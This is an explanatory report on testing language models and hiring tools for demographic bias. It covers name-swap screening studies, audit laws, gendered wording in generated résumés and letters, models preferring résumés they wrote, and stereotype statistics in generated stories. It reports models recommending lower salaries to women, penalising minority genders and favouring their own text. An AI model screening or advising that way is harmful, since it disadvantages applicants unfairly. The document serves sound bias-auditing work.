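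A model's release date does not by itself explain whether it favours men or women. Gao and colleagues see a reversal after 2023, but they tested only one model from that year. That model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured men in their yes-or-no test but women in the scoring test by An and colleagues. The answer format, the résumé contents, the names or the exact version of the model must have made a difference.

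The two studies also differ on race, though perhaps less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues report a single racial gap for each model, in which an advantage for Black women could offset a penalty for Black men. An and colleagues found both effects in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the other models they tested, all from 2024, also gave Black men lower scores.

Occupation seems to change the size of the gender gap more than its direction. In Rozado's side-by-side test, women's names did better in all 70 occupations, although the result for carpenters could be due to chance. The preference was stronger in occupations where women make up a larger share of the workforce, and that share accounts for about 23% of the variation (a correlation of 0.48). An and colleagues found that models favoured women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

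These experiments show that a name alone can change a model's decision, and that instruction-following models released since 2024 favour women more often than men when applications are otherwise identical. The evidence on race is less consistent. Explanations based on training are still conjecture, and so is the assumption that the gaps would be the same in a company's own system, with its own instructions and applicants. The newest model tested came out in April 2026, so testers can't assume which group a later model will favour.

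### How averages across jobs hide bias

Even an accurate overall figure can conceal bias in individual jobs. Suppose an agent screens 100 men and 100 women for each of two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Job B | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 85 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 1.00 |

The overall impact ratio is 1.0, but women fall below the four-fifths line in job A and men fall below it in job B. Each gap is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The agent's preference for women in job B does not help a woman applying for job A.

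Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose the agent accepts 60% of both men and women for job C, and 20% of both for job D. If 80 men and 20 women apply for C, and 20 men and 80 women apply for D, the agent selects 52 men and 28 women. Women's overall impact ratio is 0.54, although the agent accepts men and women at the same rate in each job. A tester should therefore calculate the ratio for each job before combining results.

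### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of masking in real hiring data and gives the full results of the study that Stanford HAI summarized. The vendor pymetrics screened all the applications, which went to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

In the pymetrics system, which did not use language models, applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database. The model then recommended applicants whose results looked more like the employees'.

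Across all jobs, the system recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data, Black applicants' ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For Asian applicants, the figure was 5.3%.

The 26% and 15% in Stanford HAI's summary are shares of applications, not applicants. The shares of Black and Asian applicants who applied to such positions are higher, at 31% and 19%. If the system had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-recommended group in those positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

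A name-swap test could not have found any of this, because the games contained no names. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model. The study has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so we can't tell from it whether a fairer screen would have worked equally well. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the harm.

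The researchers also examined whether one vendor's models repeatedly rejected the same people. Of applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, more than expected if each decision were independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

The same thing could happen if many employers used one language model, but that remains untested here. The pymetrics system reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, which kept its decisions consistent. Language models are often less consistent. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, found that their shortlists were unstable. This inconsistency might spread rejections across more applicants.

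### Audit rules for hiring tools

The four-fifths rule comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection and is not the legal definition of discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

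The federal position is uncertain. A 2025 executive order cast doubt on disparate-impact liability, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The EEOC's 2022 guidance on AI hiring disappeared when President Trump took office in January 2025, though Wilson and Caliskan stress that the discrimination laws themselves did not change. Lawsuits also continue, and Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

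New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, the most specific audit rule, requires employers using an automated hiring tool to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit requirement.

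The law is also narrow in scope, because the city's rules apply it to a tool only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers largely decide whether the law applies to them. Gerchick and colleagues searched for published audits from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 116, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

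The audits can miss bias for several reasons:

- **Pooled data.** Auditors may combine results from several employers and jobs, as the city's own example does. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which jobs the tool had screened for.
- **The median as a cutoff.** If a tool gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women do, but the employer interviews only the top 20, made up of 15 men and 5 women. The audit would report a ratio of 1.0, while women's ratio for interviews is 0.33.
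- **Missing information.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. If a tool selects 50 of 100 known Black applicants, and another 50 applicants of unknown race might all be Black, the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, or 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.
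- **Unrealistic test data.** Auditors may use test data when they lack enough real applications. At least one audit used randomly generated scores, which reveal nothing about the tool.

The required calculations also leave out age and disability, and they don't test whether changing a candidate's name or the order of candidates would alter a decision. A company might replace the underlying language model between annual audits.

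Enforcement has been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the recommended changes. The law was still in force in August 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

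Other states have different rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. As of June, the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but lets courts consider an employer's bias testing in discrimination cases.

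The EU AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk and requires them to be assessed before use and monitored afterwards. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for hiring systems as 2 December 2027.

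The amendment also gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help with the kind of data gap that weakens New York's audits, since an auditor can't compare selection rates by ethnicity without knowing applicants' ethnicity.

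## Testing documents written about people, and the models that read them

The hiring experiments described so far started with finished résumés and changed little more than the names. But an applicant may have asked a model to write the résumé, and the model may have written a weaker one for a woman than for a man with the same history. Swapping names afterwards can't reveal that, so the tester has to compare what the agent writes for each of them, then check whether the differences affect how a person or another model judges the applicant.

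### Generating the documents and removing the markers

The tester gives the agent the same facts twice, once about a man and once about a woman, and asks for the same document each time. Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* to test recommendation letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery training. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts for ChatGPT-5.0 about different mentors and applicants, changing only the applicant's name and pronouns within each pair.

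Tests should include both sparse and detailed prompts, because users write both. Someone who asks for "a reference for Sarah, an accountant" leaves almost all the content to the model, while someone who pastes in a full job history leaves it mostly the wording. When the prompt is sparse, the tester should list every skill, award and responsibility in each document and mark the ones the model invented. If the model invents a promotion for Daniel and a friendly manner for Sarah, Sarah has the worse letter, even if it sounds warm.

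Next the tester removes names, pronouns, titles and other explicit markers of gender, such as "chairwoman" or the name of a women's college. Both versions need the same replacements. A script that turns "she" into "they" but misses a few cases of "he" will create a difference that the model didn't cause. This takes more work in Spanish or Italian, because many adjectives and job titles also show gender.

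Any differences that remain after this step are in the content and wording. The simplest way to look for them is to count words. Mao and colleagues used LIWC, a program that sorts words into preset categories, and compared the letters on four summary measures and 28 word categories. With 32 comparisons at the usual 5% level, one or two would look significant by chance alone (32 × 0.05 = 1.6), so it is better to pick the few categories that matter before reading any letters.

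A tester can also train a classifier, a small program, on some of the stripped documents to predict whether the model wrote each one about a man or a woman, then check its predictions on the rest. With equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Both documents in a matched pair should go into the same portion. It also helps to keep whole occupations out of the training portion, to test whether wording learned from documents about nurses and welders also predicts gender among accountants.

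If a classifier can predict gender from the documents with high accuracy, the documents differ by gender. That difference doesn't necessarily disadvantage anyone, since the classifier might rely on hobbies. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a difference, because a better classifier might find one. Predictable gender still undermines the common safeguard of removing names from résumés, because employers may infer gender from the language, according to research reviewed in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*.

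### Agentic and communal wording

Researchers most often compare agentic wording, which presents someone as leading, deciding and achieving, with communal wording, which presents them as helpful, warm and supportive. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this, the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), which has 5,400 template-based prompts for biographies, professor reviews and reference letters.

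LABE uses a classifier that labels whole sentences instead of counting words. This is an improvement because "she supported the director" and "the director supported her plan" contain much the same words but describe her differently. LABE measures agency as the share of agentic sentences minus the share of communal ones. Suppose a letter about a man has six agentic sentences and four communal ones, and the matching letter about a woman has four and six. The man's letter scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the woman's scores −0.2, and the gap is 0.4.

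Wan and Chang tested ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3, and found more gender bias in the models' documents than in human-written ones. The gaps were largest when they combined race and gender, with texts about Black women consistently low in agency. Llama 3 showed the most bias overall. All three models are now old, so the ranking is of little use to someone choosing a model today, but the method still works. (Wan and Chang also propose a remedy, which rewrites only selected sentences.)

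At least one small test found a similar pattern in a newer model. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The job titles did not differ significantly between women and men, but the model tended to describe the women as emotional and empathetic and the men as strategic and analytical, a difference that a test of job titles alone would have missed.

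Research on reference letters written by people suggests that their wording can affect careers. Bocconi University's *When Your Career Is Decided by Adjectives* describes a study of academic letters that separated "standout" language, about brilliance, from "grindstone" language, about reliability and hard work. Candidates whose letters used more standout language were more likely to get a place at a top university, while grindstone language was associated with worse results, even after the researchers controlled for scientific quality. Referees may know things about a candidate that the controls don't capture, so the adjectives may not have caused all of the difference in results.

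Writing about women in more agentic language won't necessarily help them. One of the studies reviewed in the work on résumé language found that women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. A hospice looking for a nurse may also well prefer a letter that uses communal language. An agency gap is good evidence that the model treats people differently, but finding out who benefits requires testing how readers respond to the documents.

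### The PNAS study

For *Automating inequality?*, published online in PNAS on 16 November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, varying the applicant's gender and keeping the other conditions the same. They then had models score the applicants and recommend salaries. According to a Russian news report, Antipov (2026), *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the models were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

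From the start, the résumés written for women more often stressed friendliness, willingness to help colleagues and readiness to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy. Because the researchers assigned gender at random, the classifier can't have done this just by learning which jobs women usually do. But the 81% applies to these generated texts, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out, and isn't an estimate of how often an employer could guess a real applicant's gender.

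Across all occupations, the average gap in screening scores was close to zero. It was far from zero at the extremes:

- In occupations where women hold less than 10% of jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In a simulated first round of selection, their chance of getting through was 4.8 percentage points lower.
- In occupations where women hold more than 80% of jobs, women had an advantage of about the same size in scores.

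So the models penalized whichever sex was in the minority, and the penalties cancelled out in the average, as can happen when an auditor pools several jobs. Part of the penalty came from the screening model's reaction to the stated gender, since the score of an identical document could change when the researchers relabelled a woman as a man. Another part came from the wording of the résumés, which models had written.

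These effects are small, and a single employer would struggle to detect them. The 35,280 résumés amount to 60 for each combination of model and occupation. If 30 of those are for women and 30 for men, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 5 points either way. Detecting a true gap of 2 points would take roughly 390 independent résumés for each gender. The researchers could see the pattern because they combined many occupations with similar shares of women.

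When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, models recommended salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 a month less on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women, the difference reached about $186. When names signalled gender instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

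*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports an experiment with a result in the same direction. Explicitly stating that the candidate was a man raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408 (95% interval $2,097 to $2,720), and the recommendations were higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age. The gap also appeared when only names signalled gender, though it varied between models. Such advice can do harm without any employer's involvement, because a woman who takes the model's figure as objective may ask for less at interview.

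Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). This increase was over seven times the largest penalty the instruction might have corrected, and the models applied it in every kind of occupation, including those where women already had the advantage. Giving the models more detail about an applicant's education and experience reduced the differences in what they wrote but didn't remove the bias in how they scored it.

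### How far the PNAS result fits earlier ones

Carrasco Farré thinks the study explains why earlier research disagreed about which sex models favour, because opposite effects cancel out in an average. That can't fully explain the disagreement. In Rozado's side-by-side test, women's names did better in all 70 occupations, so the average wasn't hiding a penalty for women in any of them.

In both studies, women did better relative to men in jobs where they made up more of the workforce. But women did better overall in Rozado's study, where they were level with men or ahead even in the most male-dominated jobs. This difference is unlikely to come from how each study signalled gender, because Rozado's models favoured women even more when the prompt stated gender outright. More plausible reasons are that Rozado tested different models, made them choose between two finalists and didn't have them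 write a separate résumé for each gender.

Evidence from Mexico also suggests that models tend to favour the gender associated with a job. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated more than 14,000 CVs in six occupational categories and switched only the name and stated gender. Applicants for truck-driving jobs scored higher as men, and applicants for nursing and primary teaching scored higher as women. The exception was chief financial officer, where the model favoured women.

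The history of the Bocconi project also calls for some caution. In its public registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (AEARCTR-0013538), Elass (2024) planned 45,000 CVs and three conditions, in which the model was told that the applicant was a woman, that the applicant was a man, or neither. The main outcomes were differences in the CVs and in screening rates. Pay is not among those listed in the public entry, though part of the plan is private. In December 2024, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) summarized early results under the same title, reporting that models discriminated against women, and more so when models both wrote and screened the applications.

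The published average is near zero. Most of the models in the PNAS study did not exist in 2024, so the most likely reason for the change is that newer models behave differently, but a change in the analysis could also have contributed. The researchers had already reported in the early summary that the effects were strongest in male-dominated occupations, so they are less likely to have gone looking for that split after the overall gap disappeared.

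### When models prefer their own writing

A screening model may also be influenced by who or what wrote a résumé. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above equivalent text from people or other models. Slotnisky (2026) reported in *El nuevo sesgo de la IA*, published in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación*, that screening tools tend to choose résumés they generated themselves.

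In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) asked several models to choose between résumés written by people and versions written by the models. Models consistently preferred their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Applicants who wrote their own were at the greatest disadvantage in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

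If 20% of applicants with human-written résumés would make a shortlist, these figures mean that about 25% to 32% of equally good applicants using the employer's model would, a gain of roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. The selection gap in the PNAS study was 4.8 points, near the low end of that range, although the two experiments used different models and résumés.

Xu, Li and Jiang cut the bias by more than half with fixes aimed at the model's ability to recognize its own text. In one, they instructed the screener to ignore where a résumé came from, and in another, they combined its choice with the votes of other models. It is a little surprising that an instruction helped, because neutral instructions did almost nothing to reduce gender bias in the PNAS study. An employer should therefore check that the instruction works on the model in use.

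Distinguishing self-preference from a preference for polished writing takes care. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that generic AI-written CVs scored above human-written ones despite missing obvious information. This is worrying for applicants who write their own CVs, but it doesn't prove self-preference, because the platforms might give higher scores to polished writing from any model.

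Evaluators can distinguish self-preference from better writing by having two models write résumés from the same facts and having both models score all of them. Suppose model A gives its own résumés an average of 78 and model B's 75. If model B also scores A's résumés 3 points higher, A probably writes better. If model B scores the two sets equally, the 3 points reflect a difference in how the models judge, which self-preference would produce. Human ratings can help show which model's scores are skewed.

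### What rewriting does to a ranking

Many applicants ask a model to improve their existing résumé. Even if the rewriting helps everyone equally on average, it can change who gets an interview. Suppose 100 people apply, the employer interviews the top ten, and the scores before and after rewriting have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call high. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about three of the original ten will lose their place, because the best applicants' scores are close enough for small changes to reorder them.

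In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this kind of instability by creating candidate profiles at set levels of competence and turning each into several résumés that differed in wording, structure and polish. An automatic check removed any version that changed the underlying evidence. Across six setups using open models, a model's ability to identify stronger candidates was a poor predictor of how stable its decisions were. Putting the prompts in the chat format that the models had learned in training helped several of them pick better candidates but didn't eliminate the instability.

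Their automatic check is worth copying because a rewriting model may add a skill the applicant never mentioned, and a screener that rewards the addition is responding to false evidence rather than to style. Any test of rewriting also needs a second run on the original résumés. Privacy International found that the same algorithm scored identical résumés differently across attempts, so some of the top ten might change without any rewriting. If two names in the top ten change between two runs on the originals, and five change between a run on the originals and a run on the rewritten versions, rewriting accounts for roughly three of the five changes.

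The résumés also have to stay in the same order, or the test can't separate the effect of position from the effect of rewriting. When Roy and colleagues asked models to choose one of four résumés, the models picked the strongest most often when it came last, and less often the nearer it was to the top of the list.

This churn is demographic bias only if it affects some groups differently from others. To find out, the tester compares how far men and women move when the same tool rewrites their résumés, and checks whether one group tends to move up.

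### How small gaps add up

Small gaps in writing and screening can add up, just as they can across the stages of a screening system. Suppose that, for a male-dominated job, the writing model's choice of words lowers women's scores by 1 point and the screening model's response to their gender lowers them by another point. Men's scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the employer interviews anyone who scores above 78.4, as 20% of men do. These numbers are invented, but the total gap is close to the one in the PNAS study.

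| Résumé written for | Gender shown to the screener | Average score | Share interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | Man | 70 | 20.0% |
| A woman | Man | 69 | 17.3% |
| A man | Woman | 69 | 17.3% |
| A woman | Woman | 68 | 14.9% |

Testing the résumé writer and the screener separately can miss their combined effect. Swapping only the gender on a fixed résumé lowers the selection rate from 20.0% for men to 17.3% for women. The impact ratio is 0.87, above the four-fifths threshold. Testing only the effect of the wording gives the same ratio. But a woman who uses both systems has a résumé written for a woman and a screener that is given her gender. Her chance of selection is 14.9%, so the ratio is 0.74, below the threshold.

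The table adds the two penalties together, but they might interact. A screener could mark down communal wording only when it appears on a woman's résumé. The last row would then fall below 68, and testing each step separately would miss the extra loss. This is a good reason to fill in all four rows, although the test has to be large because each effect is small.

Gaps can also cancel out. If the writing model lowered women's scores by 1 point and the screener raised them by 1 point, the full system would treat women and men alike. An employer who then fixed only the screener would create a gap. Applicants choose the writing tool and employers choose the screener, so neither may know that the gaps cancel out.

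Self-preference adds to a gender gap only if men and women use different tools. Suppose the employer's model shortlists 20% of people who write their own résumés and 28% of those who use that same model. If 60% of men and 45% of women use it, 24.8% of men and 23.6% of women make the shortlist, a women-to-men ratio of 0.95. The large advantage for the tool's users produces only a small gap between men and women. If this gap multiplied with the one in the table, the overall ratio would fall from 0.74 to about 0.71. A test that had one model write every résumé would not detect the difference.

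## Testing stories, invented characters and brainstorming

Unlike a reference letter, a story about an invented nurse has no real person to misdescribe, so one story in which the nurse is a woman doesn't show whether the model is biased. But if 100 users ask for a story and every nurse is a woman, there is a pattern, which none of them would notice from their own story. Testers therefore have to look at how traits are distributed across many outputs, both for stories and for brainstorming tasks such as inventing typical customers for a product team.

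### From open prompts to a table of characters

The prompt should leave out the trait under test. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) asked models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) asked for stories of up to 100 words about characters such as an American student who excels in science. A single word can still act as a cue. "Diverse" probably changes who appears in the profiles, so the prompt is worth trying without that word.

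The next step is to collect many samples. Shieh and colleagues collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model, and Cao and colleagues collected 10,000 profiles per model. Twenty profiles from one reply are less informative than 20 from separate requests, because a model that has just invented a Korean dentist is unlikely to invent another. Cao and colleagues also deleted exact duplicates, 2,060 from Mistral-medium and three from GPT-5. Removing duplicates stops one repeated character from dominating the results, but also hides the repetition that real users would get.

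Characters' traits have to be extracted from stories, whereas profiles come with them already labelled. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had three small models read each story and choose values for 19 traits from fixed lists. The researchers took the majority answer, and recorded "unknown" if the models disagreed or the story gave no clear evidence. They also told the models not to infer one trait from another, because a model that assumes every nurse is a woman will create the association the tester is looking for. When the researchers checked 30 stories by hand, the models contradicted them on 4.8% of values and missed another 8.7%. The check covered only English and French, two of the study's ten languages.

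Stories rarely state a character's race, so Shieh and colleagues inferred it from first names, mainly using Florida voter records in which 27 million people had given their race. About 72% of Marias in their data are Latino, so they counted each Maria in a story as 0.72 of a Latino character and divided the remaining 0.28 among other groups.

### From the table to a measure of association

Suppose a tester collects 300 workplace stories with one main character each. These counts are invented:

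| | Manager | Engineer | Assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 20 | 70 | 120 |
| Men | 70 | 80 | 30 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

Women make up 40% of the characters. If gender and role were unrelated, each role would have about 40 women and 60 men. The chi-squared statistic takes the difference between each actual and expected count, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

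χ² = 10²/40 + 20²/40 + 30²/40 + 10²/60 + 20²/60 + 30²/60 ≈ 58.3

In a table of this shape, chance alone gives a total above 6.0 only about 5% of the time, so the association is real. But χ² also grows with the number of stories. Cramér's V removes that effect and runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). It divides χ² by the number of stories times one less than the smaller number of categories, here two genders, and takes the square root:

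V = √(58.3 / (300 × 1)) ≈ 0.44

V doesn't show which role is responsible. For that, the tester can use lift, which is the share of a group that has a trait divided by the share of all characters that have it. Of the 120 women, 70 are assistants (58%), compared with 33% of all characters, so the lift is 1.75.

Le Jeune and colleagues keep only pairs with a lift of at least 2. Their rule would discard every pair in this table, even though V is well above the 0.3 they require for a table with two rows. If more than half of all characters are men, the lift between any role and being a man cannot reach 2, even if every character in that role is a man. A tester who copies the rule should also look at the full table.

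### Choosing a baseline

V and lift compare each group with the model's own average, so finding out which groups are missing requires a baseline from outside the model. If all 300 characters were men, for example, there would be no association between gender and role to measure.

The simplest target is equal shares of male and female words. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) counts these words in 148,082 short children's stories and subtracts the female share from the male share, so zero is ideal. When the prompt specified no personality trait, four of the five models had gaps of 0.39 to 0.47. GPT-4o's gap of 0.43 means that about 72% of the gendered words were male. The smallest model had a gap close to zero but wrote the worst stories.

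The researchers then added traits that psychologists have found people associate with men, such as assertiveness, or with women, such as empathy. GPT-4o's gap fell to about 0.23 with one feminine trait in the prompt and rose to about 0.53 with one masculine trait. The stories with feminine traits look fairer by the equal-shares baseline only because the model followed a stereotype and included more girls. Masoudian and colleagues describe this as mitigating bias, but that description seems wrong to me.

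The shift is better reported separately from the gap. GPT-4o's shifts went in the stereotypical direction 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Flattering traits were an exception, since even the masculine ones moved stories slightly towards women on average. Counting words also can't show which character has the trait, so a story about an aggressive girl who bullies three boys would count as mostly male.

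Equal shares make less sense for religion or ethnicity, because a story about rural Poland would need as many Buddhists as Christians. Using population shares as the baseline avoids this problem. Shieh and colleagues divided each group's share of characters by its share of the US population, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares match. In stories about a single character or two characters of equal status, the typical ratio for white characters was 1.25 to 1.34, depending on the type of story. For other racial groups, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.66.

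The tester still has to decide which population to compare against. In the invented table, if women are 48% of the country's workers, their ratio is 0.40 / 0.48, or 0.83, and they are underrepresented. But if 90% of the country's assistants are women, the stories, where 70% are women, are less stereotyped than the country. The same problem arises with real output. In the profiles that Cao and colleagues collected, women were 86% of GPT-5's nurses and 100% of GPT-4.1 nano's. GPT-5 has slightly too many male nurses compared with a real figure of 90% women, but far too few compared with equal shares.

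A third baseline is fiction by people, which shows whether the model adds to the stereotypes that human writers already use. Wan and Chang made this kind of comparison for biographies and reference letters. For stories, it would be best to give human writers the same prompts as the model, because published novels differ from 200-word stories in almost every way. Passing this test is still only a modest achievement, because one model may repeat the same habits in writing for millions of people, whereas human writers' habits vary.

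A tester should choose a baseline before seeing the results and report a second alongside it, especially when the two disagree.

### Who gets the stronger role

A group can appear often and still get only the weaker parts. To test for this, Shieh and colleagues wrote a second version of each prompt with two people in unequal positions, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. They ran both versions on five models from 2023, producing 500,000 texts in all. These are the counts of some common names in the classroom stories:

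| Name | Successful student, no mentoring | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Maria was the struggling student in nearly a fifth of the 75,000 mentoring stories. A tester who counted only Latino characters would have concluded that the mentoring prompts greatly improved representation.

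Shieh and colleagues measure the problem with a subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. The ratio is about 37 for Maria and 0.54 for Sarah. Some of their ratios exceed 1,000, but these are based on very small numbers. In a short version of the study published in 2025, Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Two more star students called Juan would have cut that ratio by two-thirds, so the counts are more informative than the ratio. The models are also long out of date, but rerunning the prompts on a current one is inexpensive.

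Counts don't capture what happens in a story. In one story by Claude 2.0, John patiently tutors Maria in Spanish, her native language. *We Don't Talk About That*, by Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, combined counting with close reading of generated stories in Swedish and English, and found that models often treated dominant identities as the default. An example would be a story that mentions ethnicity only for characters who aren't white.

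Characters from one group may also be too much alike. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) calls this homogeneity bias. Ten stories about immigrants who overcome hardship may each be good, but together they suggest that all immigrants' lives follow that pattern. The tester can measure how similar the texts about each group are to one another, then compare the groups.

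### Stereotypes that nobody listed in advance

Researchers designed the tests described so far to find patterns they already suspected. Le Jeune and colleagues instead searched for any pair of traits that appeared together unusually often. Each of their prompts specifies one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as playing chess. The model then writes a story of about 200 words that reveals the character's background. These prompts are only partly open, and few users would ask for so much demographic detail, but the model still chooses every other trait. With 79 trait values, 36 situations, ten languages and 23 models, the study produced more than 650,000 stories.

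The researchers found 1,580 associations and showed them to 247 people in the UK, with about eight people rating each one. They counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model gave non-binary characters a disproportionate number of jobs in the arts and gave characters with low incomes little education. Twelve models linked being Jewish with finance. Ten linked it with high income, although the company's own summary, *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation* (Le Jeune and Rivera Campos, 2026), gives the number as 23.

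The raters classed some surprising links as harmful, such as those between living in a city and having no children, and between poor health and disability. It is worth reading a model's list of harmful links before treating a count of 45 as worse than a count of 20.

The same 23 models rated the associations too, and their average ratings broadly agreed with people's (a correlation of 0.62). According to Le Jeune and Rivera Campos, every model produced associations that it had rated as harmful. One explanation is that a model writes one story at a time, and a single story with a Jewish banker is not a stereotype. The pattern appears only across hundreds of stories, and only the rating task presented it to the models. A model's ability to recognize a stereotype in a list is therefore poor evidence that it will avoid that stereotype in its writing.

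Compared with people, the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, education and income by up to about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and slightly overrated the harm of gender stereotypes. The differences are small, but a judge model with the same bias would understate some of the most common problems in the stories.

About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so testing only in English would miss many of them. The true share may be lower, because each model wrote only 36 stories per trait value in each language. With so few stories, a weak association could easily reach significance in French and fall just short in Italian.

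A table of two traits can also tie a stereotype to the wrong trait. In the English stories, 46% of Christian characters came from Latin America and 78% had low incomes. Le Jeune and colleagues think the harmful associations with Christians in English are really stereotypes of poor Latin American immigrants.

### Whether newer models do better

Cao and colleagues' method, the Persona Brainstorm Audit, is designed for comparing versions of a model. They paired each of four identity traits (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) with each of four social ones (class, education, occupation and interests), and calculated V for each of the 16 pairs. They rescaled V because the conventional cutoff for a large effect falls as the number of categories rises. A rescaled score above 1 means the association exceeds that cutoff.

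The prompt doesn't supply any categories, so the models use their own words. GPT-3.5 described ethnicity in 42 ways and GPT-5 in 1,128. For the analysis, the researchers had GPT-5 merge the descriptions into six ethnic groups and 18 types of occupation, and people checked the result. A different grouping would give somewhat different scores.

The average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Model size didn't explain the pattern, since the small GPT-5 nano scored 0.71.

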